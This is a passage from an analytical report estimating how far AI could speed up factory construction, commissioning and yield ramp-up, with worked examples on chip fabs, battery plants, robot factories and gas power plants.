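| Ford, Louisville | 8–10 months | petrol to electric production | a building of 3 million square feet, utilities, trained workers |
| xAI, Memphis | 122 days | conversion to a working data centre | the building, portable turbines |

All three owners avoided at least one slow phase, so these times don't predict how long a new kind of plant on a new site would take. A chip factory would gain much less from an empty appliance factory, because it needs a cleanroom and floors that hardly vibrate. But an AI planning a robot factory on a short schedule would probably look first for a disused car plant.

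*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night, with AI running the logistics, could build large factories in three to six months. This estimate is a guess based on the fastest human projects, and it seems plausible for car or robot assembly plants. It assumes the equipment is ready when the building is.

### Scheduling the crews

Changing the order of the work can save time even if nobody works faster. Suppose a job has two rooms, and the pipefitters have to finish in each room before the electricians can start there. Room A needs two weeks of pipework and six of electrical work, while room B needs six weeks of pipework and two of electrical work. If both crews begin with room A, they finish both rooms in ten weeks. If they begin with room B, the electricians stand idle for the first six weeks and the job takes 14 weeks.

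Choosing the order in which a crew works through rooms is easy with two rooms but hard with 20, which have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Real projects also have late deliveries and sick workers. Scheduling software starts from a list of tasks, each with its duration, crew, materials, work space and the tasks that must come before it. The software chooses an order and simulates the job day by day, with random disruptions. It repeats this thousands of times and keeps the orders that finish early in most simulations. When a real delivery fails to arrive, managers can rerun the simulations from that day's position and send the crew to another room.

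McKinsey recommends such scheduling for fabs, but the only saving it reports comes from a simpler tool. On one fab project, a shared digital platform for tracking progress and risks, along with other management measures, cut the timeline by eight weeks. If the project was as long as Exyte's typical 24 months of construction, the saving was about 8%. McKinsey earns money from advising such projects and doesn't say how it estimated the timeline without these measures.

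Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025) describes a tool from Westinghouse and Google that reads the 3D model of an AP1000 reactor and creates the construction tasks, which takes people months. Westinghouse demonstrated it on a single room with 345 tasks. The AI predicted that the room would take about 160 days, including likely disruptions. Ten rounds of optimisation cut the estimated cost from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million. A person then reviews and approves the changes.

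These are estimates from a demonstration, and a whole reactor has hundreds of thousands of tasks. Westinghouse gave the saving in dollars, so it is unclear how many of the 160 days would be saved. Much of the benefit would also depend on things outside the model. The software can't send electricians to another room if their contract covers only the first one, and reordering tasks doesn't help when the whole site is waiting for a transformer.

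### Why construction productivity has stagnated

Earlier tools have not made construction workers much more productive. Output per hour in American construction grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing (McKinsey figures, cited in Potter 2025, *Labor Productivity in Construction*). *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson 2022) calculates that value added per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh 2025) puts the fall over the same period at more than 30%.

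The size of the fall depends on how economists adjust for inflation. Official construction prices have risen about two percentage points a year faster than prices in general since 1970. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, the decline disappeared and construction almost kept up with the rest of the economy. Physical measures avoid this problem and support stagnation more than a steep decline. Potter cites a government study that found that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962, while recent estimates are around 86.5. Modern houses have more bathrooms and must withstand stronger winds and earthquakes, so builders get somewhat more done in those hours.

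A lack of machines doesn't explain the stagnation. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold after 1950, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. After 1970, spending on software and similar assets also added to construction's capital faster than it did in the wider economy, though it started from nothing. Productivity still kept falling behind, which suggests that buying AI may not be enough for builders to benefit from it.

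Potter puts much of the blame on variety. Sites differ in soil, slope and utility connections, and the United States has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, each with its own requirements. Builders therefore can't repeat the same steps often enough to refine them. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, 2026) object that the number of homes built per worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, so nothing inherent to construction prevents progress. They blame local land-use rules. Yeh explains that such rules discourage large projects and keep building firms small.

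If variety is the main obstacle, an AI that can cheaply work out a new plan for every site would address it directly. If land-use rules are the main obstacle, better planning won't do much until the rules change. However, both arguments rest mostly on housing. Chip and car companies already build on a large scale, so small firms and projects are less of a problem for them.

Productivity also measures output per hour of labour, so a project with low productivity can still finish quickly if it has enough workers. Builders finished the Empire State Building in 410 days in 1930 and 1931 with thousands of workers and no computers. The long stagnation in productivity is therefore weak evidence that construction can't be fast. It matters more under cognitive automation, because the number of skilled workers then limits how many plants can be built at once.

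### Off-site fabrication

Builders can move some of those hours into a workshop, where workers assemble a section of pipes, cables and supports on a steel frame. A crane later sets the whole section in place. This saves time mainly because work in the workshop and on site can happen at the same time. If a set of pipes takes eight weeks to assemble, workers can do it in the workshop while the foundations harden, and the site crew may then need only a week to connect it.

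In 2015, the Chinese company Broad used this method to put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, after spending four and a half months making the 2,736 modules. Even including those months, construction was very fast, but the 19-day figure excludes most of the work.

Potter finds that factory building has generally failed to make construction much more efficient. Modules need extra steel to withstand transport and extra joints to fit together, and a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. McKinsey adds that a project with several workshops has more deliveries and quality checks to manage. These objections are mostly about cost, and an owner in a hurry may be willing to pay more. But badly made modules can also delay a project, as they did at Vogtle. Giorgio Locatelli, an engineering professor on a panel in the National Academies' *Pathways for New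 Nuclear Development* (2025), said that cost overruns on nuclear projects come mostly from construction mistakes, and recommended more factory fabrication as one way to avoid such mistakes. But he said that no company would pay for a reactor factory before it had orders for reactors.

Repeating a whole plant saves time too. Another panellist said that China had cut the construction of two related reactor types from about nine years to less than six, and the second new unit at Vogtle took much less time than the first. People applied what they had learned on the earlier unit to the next one. AI managers could in principle give every site the lessons of all the others from its first day, although a human crew would still need to practise the physical work.

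### Robots on site

Earthmoving is one of the easier site jobs to automate, because an excavator repeats a few movements over a large open area and small errors rarely matter. Mines have used driverless haul trucks since 2008. The American start-up Bedrock Robotics fits existing excavators with sensors and computers. In late 2025 its machines loaded trucks on a real factory site under human supervision, and the company planned its first excavators without operators for 2026. Other, single-purpose machines print floor plans onto concrete, drill holes in ceilings and tie reinforcing bars on bridge decks.

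General-purpose robots are making progress in factories. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a production line is much easier for a robot than a building site. A production line has a flat floor, constant lighting and parts that arrive at the same place. On a building site, the route to the work may change overnight, and the next task may be at the top of a ladder in a half-finished room.

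Errors are also harder to fix on a site. A robot that drops a part on a production line can often pick up another. If robots made a fab's 100,000 cleanroom connections with the same 96% success rate, 4,000 would be faulty, and some would be behind walls or under insulation. Picking parts is a different task from joining pipes, so the calculation only illustrates how reliable the robots would have to be. Robots could test every joint before anyone covered it, which would catch many errors but take extra time.

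How much sooner a project finishes depends heavily on which jobs robots can do. Suppose a plant takes 24 months to build, with four for ground works, three for foundations, five for the structure and 12 for mechanical and electrical installation. Excavators that worked 168 hours a week instead of 50 would cut the ground works to about 1.2 months, and the whole project would finish 12% sooner. The same increase in hours for mechanical and electrical installation would save more than eight months, or 35%, but robots are least ready for that work, which is done in crowded ceilings.

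## Commissioning and the ramp to full output

Commissioning a large plant can take most of a year. The two new reactors at Vogtle each took more than eight months just to get from fuel loading to commercial operation.

*Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008) places the boundary between commissioning and ramp-up at the acceptance test. The supplier is responsible for the plant until it passes the test, after which the owner takes over.

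### From installed equipment to a working plant

Engineers commission a process or power plant one system at a time. They usually begin with electricity, compressed air and cooling water, because everything else needs them.

The first big job is to check every circuit and instrument. A technician applies a known pressure or voltage at the instrument while a colleague in the control room checks the reading. The colleague then sends a command to a valve, and the technician confirms that it moves. Suppose a plant has 5,000 such circuits and a pair of technicians needs half an hour for each. Ten pairs working 50 hours a week would take five weeks. Ten pairs of robots working around the clock at the same pace would take a week and a half. Under cognitive automation, AI could plan the route and suggest why a reading is wrong, but for many checks someone still has to stand at the instrument.

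To pressure-test the pipes, crews fill them with water, raise the pressure well above the normal operating level and look for leaks. They hold the pressure only briefly, but filling, draining and drying a large system can take days. They also flush out dirt and welding debris. In a steam power plant, they do this by blowing steam through the pipes at high speed, with a polished metal plate in its path. They repeat this until the plate shows very few marks, because a grain of metal could damage a turbine blade, and nobody knows beforehand how many repeats that will take.

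Cold runs come next. Engineers run each motor without a load to check that it turns in the right direction, then run the pumps with water. Hot runs bring the plant up to its working temperature. A furnace's new lining contains water, which can turn to steam and burst the lining if the furnace heats too fast, so operators raise the temperature over several days.

At start-up, operators bring in the real fuel or raw materials. In a nuclear plant, they raise the power in stages and run tests at each one. Finally, the performance test shows whether the plant reaches the output and efficiency required by the contract.

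| Step | Debugging | Waits fixed by physics or safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit and instrument checks | Wrong wiring, labels and settings | Almost none, since labour sets the pace |
| Pressure tests and cleaning | Leaks, blocked pipes | Holding pressure, drying, repeated flushing |
| Cold runs | Vibration, wrong rotation, faulty control logic | Hours of running until bearing temperatures settle |
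| Hot runs | Leaks and jams as parts expand | Slow heating and cooling |
| Start-up | Unstable controls, unexpected shutdowns | Power stages and the tests required at each |
| Performance test | Little, if the earlier steps went well | The agreed length of the run |

AI can shorten debugging much more than it can shorten the waits, though a fault often means repeating a wait. At Vogtle, engineers starting up the first new reactor found a vibrating pipe that needed extra support. At the second reactor, a motor fault in one of the four main coolant pumps delayed the start. AI might have diagnosed either fault sooner, but people would still have had to brace the pipe and replace the pump.

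### Testing control software before the plant exists

Software causes much of the debugging. Wünsch cites older German studies that found that errors in control software were the most common disruption during commissioning. One traced more than 85% of faults and damage to mistakes made during development. Programmers often can't test their work on the machine until it is at the customer's site, where they have to fix any errors in a hurry.

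Virtual commissioning lets engineers run those tests before the real machine is assembled. They connect the control software, often running on the real controller, to a computer model of the plant. When the controller commands a valve to open, the model calculates the flow and returns the readings that real sensors would give. Engineers can also simulate a jammed conveyor or a failed sensor without endangering anyone.

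Wünsch reports a controlled experiment from 2006 that measured the benefit. Sixty developers wrote and commissioned the control software for the same small machine, a can press with 10 actuators and 17 sensors. Half of them could test their software on a virtual press first. At the start of real commissioning, that group's software met 84% of the requirements on average, compared with 37% for the others. The group then needed 75% less time for real commissioning, but only 15% less time in total.

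The 75% cut in commissioning time would account for the 15% overall saving if commissioning took a fifth of the total time and programming took equally long in both groups. If commissioning took more than a fifth, the developers with the virtual press must have spent some of the saved time on longer programming.

The task in the experiment lasted about two and a half hours, so it is weak evidence about a refinery with thousands of instruments. The developers also received a finished model of the press, but building the model is the largest part of the work in a real project. Better evidence from real projects is hard to get. *Use of virtual commissioning*, the original article, notes in its abstract that the course of commissioning is too unpredictable for anyone to measure the time saved. No company builds the same plant twice, under the same conditions and with the same people, to compare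 the two methods.

AI could remove much of the work of building simulation models. The agents in *Sketch2Simulation* already turn process diagrams into simulations, and general-purpose AI models can write control code and invent faults to test it against. This would make virtual commissioning affordable for plants where it doesn't pay today. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly demonstrations on single tasks, so the old experiment is still a better guide to the time saved. A new risk is that the same AI could misread a diagram and repeat the error in both the simulation and the control software, so that the software would pass the test but fail in the plant.

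Some work, such as adjusting motors and aligning sensors, has to wait for the real machine. Wünsch cites a 1990 estimate that engineers can test about 80% of a control system's functions in advance. Suppose a 40-month project includes six months of commissioning, four of them spent debugging. Cutting the debugging by 75% would save three months, or 7.5% of the project.

### Rounds of learning in a chip factory

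A gas power plant can deliver full output the day after it passes its performance test, but a new fab can still produce mostly faulty chips even with thousands of correctly installed machines.

Chipmaking involves hundreds of steps in sequence, and small losses add up. If each of 500 steps spoils 0.1% of the chips, 61% work at the end, compared with 95% if each step spoils 0.01%. To reduce the losses, engineers run wafers through the whole process, look for defects, work out the causes, change the settings and run more wafers.

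A simple model shows which part of this work matters most. Let *N* be the number of rounds, *c* the time a batch of wafers needs to pass through the fab, and *a* the time engineers need to analyse the results and decide what to change. The ramp-up then takes

*T* = *N*(*c* + *a*).

If each of six rounds takes 90 days in the fab and 14 days of analysis, *T* is 6 × (90 + 14) = 624 days. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is within the one to two years that TSMC's C.C. Wei gives for a ramp-up.

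| What changes | Total (days) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 624 | – |
| Analysis takes 1 day instead of 14 | 546 | 12.5% |
| Wafers take 60 days instead of 90 | 444 | 29% |
| Three rounds instead of six | 312 | 50% |
| Three rounds, with 1 day of analysis | 273 | 56% |

AI tools already work on the analysis. *SemiFA* (2026) describes agents that examine inspection images and equipment records, suggest the cause of a defect and write the engineer's report. The full system scored 0.86 points higher on a five-point scale than a version given only the images. GPT-4o, an old AI model, did the scoring, so the scores don't measure how often the suggested cause was right. Even instant analysis would save only 13.5% in this example, unless it also led to fewer rounds.

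Shortening *c* would save more. Kalir and Rozen (2018) explain that engineers learn faster and improve yield sooner when wafers spend less time in the fab. As with transformers, some of that time is spent waiting in a queue, in this case for busy machines. An AI scheduler could let test wafers go first. A new fab often has spare capacity early in its ramp-up, so this might displace little other production. Better scheduling would not shorten the processing itself, which takes weeks.

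Robots would help less here than on the building site, because modern fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. The difference between cognitive and full automation is therefore fairly small for chip yield.

### Partial runs and parallel batches

Wafers don't always have to go through the whole process. To test one group of steps, engineers can run a wafer through only those steps and measure it. Suppose four of the six rounds need only a partial run of 20 days and the other two need the full 90. The ramp-up then takes

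4 × (20 + 14) + 2 × (90 + 14) = 344 days

instead of 624. Faster analysis also becomes more valuable, because it now makes up a larger share of each round. Cutting it to one day brings the total down to 266 days, a saving of 23%.

A partial run can reveal only faults that are visible by the time it ends. Residue from an early cleaning step may look harmless until it ruins an electrical contact 300 steps later, so a fab still needs complete runs.

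Engineers can also try several settings at the same time. For example, they can test five gas pressures on different wafers in one round. This works well when they know what to vary, but it doesn't help when one fault hides another. If the transistors on a chip are short-circuited, nobody can tell whether the wiring above them would have worked.

A fab can also start a new test batch every week without waiting for the last one to finish. The engineers then get results every week, but each result comes from a test they started three months earlier. An AI that planned these batches well would choose tests whose results would still be useful three months later.

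Manufacturers also commonly run samples of finished chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to find early failures. They can make the next round of wafers during the test, but it delays the first sale if a customer insists on seeing the results.

### Could AI manage with fewer rounds?

The number of rounds depends partly on how often a fix works. Suppose a fab has three serious problems, which its engineers find one after another, and each attempted fix has a 50% chance of working. Each problem then takes two rounds on average, so the three take six. If AI raised the chance to 75%, the average total would fall to four. An AI that always chose the right fix would reduce it to three, halving the ramp-up.

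*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-designed test of whether algorithms can find good settings with fewer experiments. Engineers and algorithms competed on simulated wafers to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. Each combination of settings cost $1,000 to try, and each batch cost another $1,000.

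The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms that started with no knowledge of etching made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat the engineer. But the best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000 when it took over from the engineer partway, with the engineer's data and a narrower search range. Handing over earlier or later gave worse results. The engineer was better at finding roughly the right settings, and the algorithm was better at fine-tuning them.

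A method that halves the cost can still take longer if it needs more rounds. The engineers tried four combinations per round on average, while the algorithms tried one. At the contest's prices, $20,000 buys four rounds of four combinations or ten rounds of one. For a single etching step the extra rounds hardly matter, because the result comes back quickly. With full runs of 90 days, each extra round would add 90 days, so the algorithm would have to propose several combinations at once.

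Language models start with some knowledge of the process, which those algorithms lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated machine that coats wafers in very thin layers. The agents had to find how long to supply each of two gases to complete every layer. They reported success in all but one of 200 runs.

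Some of those reported successes were premature. On a slow process with a poor first guess, GPT-5 stopped after an average of 18 experiments in six rounds, when the layers had reached only 86% of their full growth. The older o3 used 26 experiments in eight rounds and reached 92%. With a better first guess, GPT-5 needed only eight experiments in about four rounds and reached 99%. Newer models would probably be better at stopping at the right point, but a good first guess is likely to remain valuable.

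Measurements from real factories show smaller gains. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a chipmaker whose interpretable model of an etching step identified certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning as important. After an engineer controlled some of these more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. At a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors, changes chosen by an interpretable AI model cut yield loss by 21.7% in a field experiment. A cut of that size would raise a 90% yield to about 92%.

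Both factories were already in production and had data from many past wafers, which a fab at the start of its ramp-up lacks. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), which predicts a light sensor's performance from process data, had data from only about fourteen fabrication runs. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that one chip process usually takes around a hundred experiments, out of potentially trillions of combinations.

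PDF Solutions' *Increase Learning Rates by up to 2x, Reduce Ramp Time* makes a bolder commercial claim, advertising ramp-ups that are up to 50% shorter. The company has relevant experience from more than 100 yield ramps since 1999, but 50% is the best case. Some chipmakers already use such services, so today's ramp-up times may include part of the saving.

### Why simulation doesn't replace wafers

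If a computer could predict yield accurately, a fab could do most of its test rounds without wafers. This is difficult mainly because the steps affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and the same defect can also come from contamination, a worn machine or a slightly different batch of material. A simulator would need data on all of these, but the fab's sensors don't always record it.

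Other faults appear only at high volume. A process may work on a few test wafers and fail when the fab runs a thousand a day, because machines heat up, get dirty or drift. At the smallest dimensions, quantum effects make transistors harder to predict. Engineers also can't build a type of defect into a simulator before anyone has seen it.

These are good reasons to expect that a fab will always need some wafer runs, but weaker reasons to expect that it will need as many as today. A simulator can be useful without predicting the final yield if it rules out enough bad settings to make the next round more likely to succeed. In the example with three problems, a simulator that raised the success rate of fixes from 50% to 75% would save two rounds, or 208 days. AI could also correct the simulator after every batch and use data from other fabs with the same machines.

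The contest run by Kanarik and colleagues only partly supports this reply. They used simulated wafers partly because uncontrolled variation in real wafers, machines and measurements would have made the results hard to interpret. An AI in a real fab would have to deal with that variation. For a new process, a fall from six rounds to three or four seems plausible, but a fall to one would require the kind of simulator that the objection rules out.

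### Copying a proven process in Arizona

The surest way to need fewer rounds is to copy a process that already works, as TSMC did in Arizona. The head of TSMC's Arizona business said in October 2024 that the early yield of its first fab there was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*).

That is impressive for a new plant with a new workforce, but the comparison with Taiwan overstates the achievement. TSMC had already used the same process in Taiwan for more than two years and optimised the settings. Arizona also began mostly with small chips of around 100 square millimetres, while one of the Taiwanese plants was making graphics chips of almost 800 square millimetres.

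Chip size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, the yield of a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres is roughly

*Y* = e^(−*AD*).

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, a 100-square-millimetre chip has a yield of about 90% and an 800-square-millimetre chip about 45%. Two fabs with the same defect density can therefore report very different yields if their chips differ in size.

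TSMC's Arizona schedule has been less impressive than its yields there. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC delayed full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, partly because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the machines. It also postponed the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026, TSMC brought the second fab's date forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

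| | First Arizona fab | Second Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Original target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Installation of machines begins | December 2022 | July–September 2026 (planned) |
| Volume production | around the start of 2025 | second half of 2027 (planned) |
| Time between the two | about 2 years | about 10–17 months |

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) gives the installation date for the second fab and reports that qualifying the production lines and ramping up can take up to a year after the machines are in place. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, the second fab will take perhaps half to two-thirds as long as the first. Some of the improvement must come from having trained installers and suppliers nearby, rather than from better process knowledge.

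TSMC's experience with its first American plant was much worse. The company decided in 1996 to build WaferTech, in Washington state, and took four years to get operations back to normal after a chaotic start. Patel and colleagues report that the plant earned 20 to 25% less margin on identical products, even though its parent company knew how to make chips.

Copying an existing fab also can't protect a new one from local accidents. In 2025 an outage at a gas supplier sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC's plants in Taiwan have their own gas supply on site, while the Arizona fab relies on an outside company. A simulation based on the Taiwanese process would probably not have included that failure.

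Someone also has to do the learning once for each new process. TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because the ramp-up needs close contact with its research engineers, according to Wei in *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026). The Arizona fabs get the process later. An AI system building many copies of an existing fab could skip most of the rounds if it had TSMC's settings, which are closely guarded secrets. Without those settings, or for a new generation of chips, it would have to go through the rounds itself.

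### Northvolt and products with faster feedback

The Swedish battery maker Northvolt had money, customers and political support, but no proven process of its own to copy. It made its first battery cell at its factory in Skellefteå in December 2021. The factory's first stage had a planned capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year, but output in 2023 was less than 1% of that. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

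Slow feedback can't explain Northvolt's failure. A battery cell takes a few weeks to make, much of it spent on a slow first charge and a period of storage that reveals which cells lose their charge. In the model, six rounds, each with 21 days to make a batch and 14 days to analyze it, give a ramp-up of 210 days. Northvolt had time for many more rounds. It was training an inexperienced workforce on machines from foreign suppliers while trying to make its own cathode material and planning factories in other countries.

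Optimists can argue that good AI managers would have spotted Northvolt's problems early and dropped the side projects, and that AI could have supplied the experience its staff lacked. Sceptics can reply that the company hired experienced people and raised billions of dollars, and still couldn't get its machines to produce good cells in quantity. Asian battery makers have much of the knowledge of how to run such machines, and an AI can't learn it from public documents. It would have to buy it, hire people who have it or run its own experiments.

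If the model is right, AI could help more with batteries than with chips. Faster analysis can save at most *a*/(*c* + *a*) of the ramp-up, so it matters more where production is quick. The figures below are again only illustrative.

| Product | Production time per round (days) | Analysis and changes (days) | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 | 14 | 13% |
| Battery cells | 21 | 14 | 40% |
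| Robots on an assembly line | 1 | 6 | 86% |

On an assembly line, workers notice within hours that a part doesn't fit. Most of the delay comes from finding the cause, changing the design and reprogramming the machines. AI could do all of that much faster, but any new part or tool would still take time to make.

Fast feedback doesn't guarantee a fast ramp-up, as Tesla found with its Model 3. The company wanted to build 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017 and got there about six months late. Elon Musk later said too much automation had been a mistake, and Tesla replaced some robots with people. Robots have improved a lot since then, and virtual commissioning suits assembly lines well because the simulation mainly has to represent moving solid parts. A company building its first robot factory would still need to allow some months to fix faults the simulation missed.

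## How much sooner a single plant could be finished

Figures from Exyte and TSMC imply that an American chip factory takes about 56 months from the decision to build until full output. If AI did nearly all the paperwork and nothing else changed, it would take about 47 months. It would take about 29 months if the government also waived the permits and the owner copied an existing factory, built at Taiwanese speed and had the machines ready. These totals are this report's own calculations, and some of the inputs are guesses.

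### Three cases for an American chip factory

Exyte gives 14 months for design and permits and another 24 until wafer production can start. The calculation assumes six months for design and eight for permits, then 16 for the building and eight for installing and testing the machines. Most machines take only hours or days to install and tune, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, but installing a first group and getting it to work takes months. For the ramp-up, the calculation assumes 18 months, the middle of C.C. Wei's range.

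The owner orders the EUV lithography machines once the design is complete and waits 18 months for them, the top of the usual range. At today's pace they arrive six months before the building is ready, so they don't delay the project.

Document and analysis work takes four months of the design, three of the permitting, one of the installation and 2.4 of the ramp-up. The ramp-up figure assumes 14 days of analysis in every 104-day test round, as in the earlier yield example. The remaining time in each stage is manual work or waiting for suppliers, officials, soil tests and wafers. AI cuts the document and analysis work by 90%.

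| Months | Today | AI does the paperwork | Permits waived as well | Fast copy, machines ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Permits | 8 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Building | 16 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Extra wait for machines | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Installing and testing machines | 8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Ramp-up | 18 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| **Total** | **56** | **46.6** | **43.3** | **29** |
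| Critical before installation | permits and building | permits and building | machine delivery | building |

Automating the paperwork saves 9.4 months, or 17%. This result doesn't depend much on the guesses about how much of each phase is paperwork. Even if design and permitting were entirely paperwork, the factory would still take 41.5 months.

Permits can delay a fab. Zafar reports in *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* that construction equipment was at work on TSMC's third Arizona fab within hours of the approval. In the calculation, a waiver removes 5.3 months of permitting but brings the finish forward by only 3.3 months, because the building then has to wait two months for the machines.

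A new customer may have to wait longer than 18 months for machines. ASML had sold nearly all of its planned 2027 output of standard EUV machines by July 2026, according to a transcript of its earnings call (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026)). If a new customer had to wait 30 months, the factory would take about 55 months with AI doing the paperwork, and waiving the permits would save no time.

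The fast copy needs only a month of design, to fit the plant to its site. Construction takes 13 months, Exyte's figure for Taiwan, and a proven process halves the number of test rounds. The first wafers could start after 21 months. TSMC's first Arizona fab took five years, but PhoneArena's *TSMC will be producing cutting-edge chips in the U.S. faster* reports that the company has said later American fabs will take two years or less to build and open. That is a similar target, and it comes from the company with the most relevant experience.

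The shorter ramp-up is the least certain part of the fast copy. TrendForce notes that the most advanced chips now take more than 1,000 steps to make and that their production may take longer to transfer to a new plant. If the ramp-up were not halved, the fast copy would take 37 months.

People still do the manual work in all these cases. If robots put up the building in six months, the upper end of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fast copy would take 22 months, including 15 to install the machines and ramp up. That range is for large factories in general, and a fab's cleanroom is harder to build than an assembly hall.

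The calculation also leaves out better scheduling. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that AI scheduling shortened the timeline of a North American fab project by two months, or 10%. The same saving would bring the timeline of the factory with automated paperwork down to just under 45 months. If the permits were waived as well, better scheduling would save no time, because the building would stand empty for longer before the machines arrived.

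### Robot factories and gas power plants

A robot factory would gain more from AI. Suppose one takes 30 months today, with four for design, six for permits, 14 for building and equipping the plant, and six for the ramp-up. The first 24 months match Denain and Rivière's low figure for a new factory in the West. If paperwork and analysis take three months of the design, two of the permitting and five of the ramp-up, and AI cuts that time by 90%, the total falls to 21 months. Also waiving the permits would bring it to about 17. A copy of the factory could reach full output in about eight months, with two weeks of design changes, six months of construction at the fastest Chinese pace and six weeks of ramp-up.

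Most of the factory's advantage over a chip plant comes from its shorter ramp-up. Permits and construction determine the schedule at first, and construction alone does once the government waives the permits. This assumes the factory can get enough gears for the robots' joints. An owner in the United States could expect a similar result from converting a disused car plant.

Faster paperwork or a permit waiver would not speed up a gas power plant much. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for 2031, and a developer can finish the drawings and get the permits long before then. If the turbine takes 60 months to arrive and crews need another six to install it and start it up, the plant takes 66 months. AI might take a few weeks off the start-up.

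Having a turbine ready would save much more time. An owner who already had one and didn't have to wait for permits should need less than the two years the US Energy Information Administration assumes for a plant with only a combustion turbine.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has published an estimate of how fast world chip output would grow if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. Over the next two to three years, output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. Output of leading-edge chips, the kind used for AI, would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%. He doesn't think capable humanoid robots would change these figures much.

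He gets all of his new growth rates by multiplying the existing ones by 1.2 or 1.3. He is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but he admits that the 20 to 30% increase is a guess, based on his own experience and on reading about how long fabs take. He sets out to look at the next decade, but his figures cover only two to three years.

The most important premise is that equipment makers can't expand quickly. ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, and its suppliers would also need time to grow. He also argues that a leading-edge process needs one to two years of physical wafer runs, however good the analysis. The evidence on yield supports this second claim, at least for new processes.

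His premise about fixed physical times is weaker, because builders seldom wait for concrete to reach full strength, which he says often takes about a month. He expects AI planning to save three to six months on construction as a whole.

He expects little from robots because fabs are already highly automated and because a robot that fitted the wrong seal during a repair could cause enormous losses. He doesn't regard the shortage of technicians as a hard limit, since entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

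His estimate is for growth in output, but it can be compared with the time saved on a single plant. If leading-edge output grows by 14% a year and every new plant is finished 9.4 months sooner, output at any given date is about 11% higher. Growth at his top rate of 18.2%, instead of 14%, also makes output about 11% higher after three years.

The close match is partly luck. If an owner decided to build a fab on the day such AI arrived, it would not reach full output within three years, even with the paperwork automated. Any extra chips in that period would have to come from existing plants or ones already under construction, so his short horizon almost guarantees a small effect.

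### How well the estimate holds up

ASML's plans show that equipment output is less rigid than he suggests. The company sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) gave its capacity for standard EUV machines as around 65 for 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. By October it was exploring ways to go beyond the 2028 increase.

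*ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML can make both 30% increases without new cleanrooms. AI engineers might be good at this kind of improvement, getting much more out of existing halls. ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

The engineer says only that output is hard to expand rapidly, and ASML still can't meet demand. Chip output may also grow more slowly than machine output, because newer chips need more EUV steps per wafer. But each year's machines add to those already installed, and ASML keeps making them more productive. Even without better AI, 14% annual growth in leading-edge capacity may be too low a baseline.

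The gap between Taiwan and the United States is good evidence that much of the delay is organisational. In VerWey's data for the 2010s, fabs took about nine months longer to go from the start of construction to production in the United States than in Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest reports that Blaschitz gave the example of a very large American-owned fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months. He credited experience and Taiwan's good local suppliers. TSMC learned how much these matter when it built its first Arizona fab, where workers struggled with safety and management problems (Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024)).

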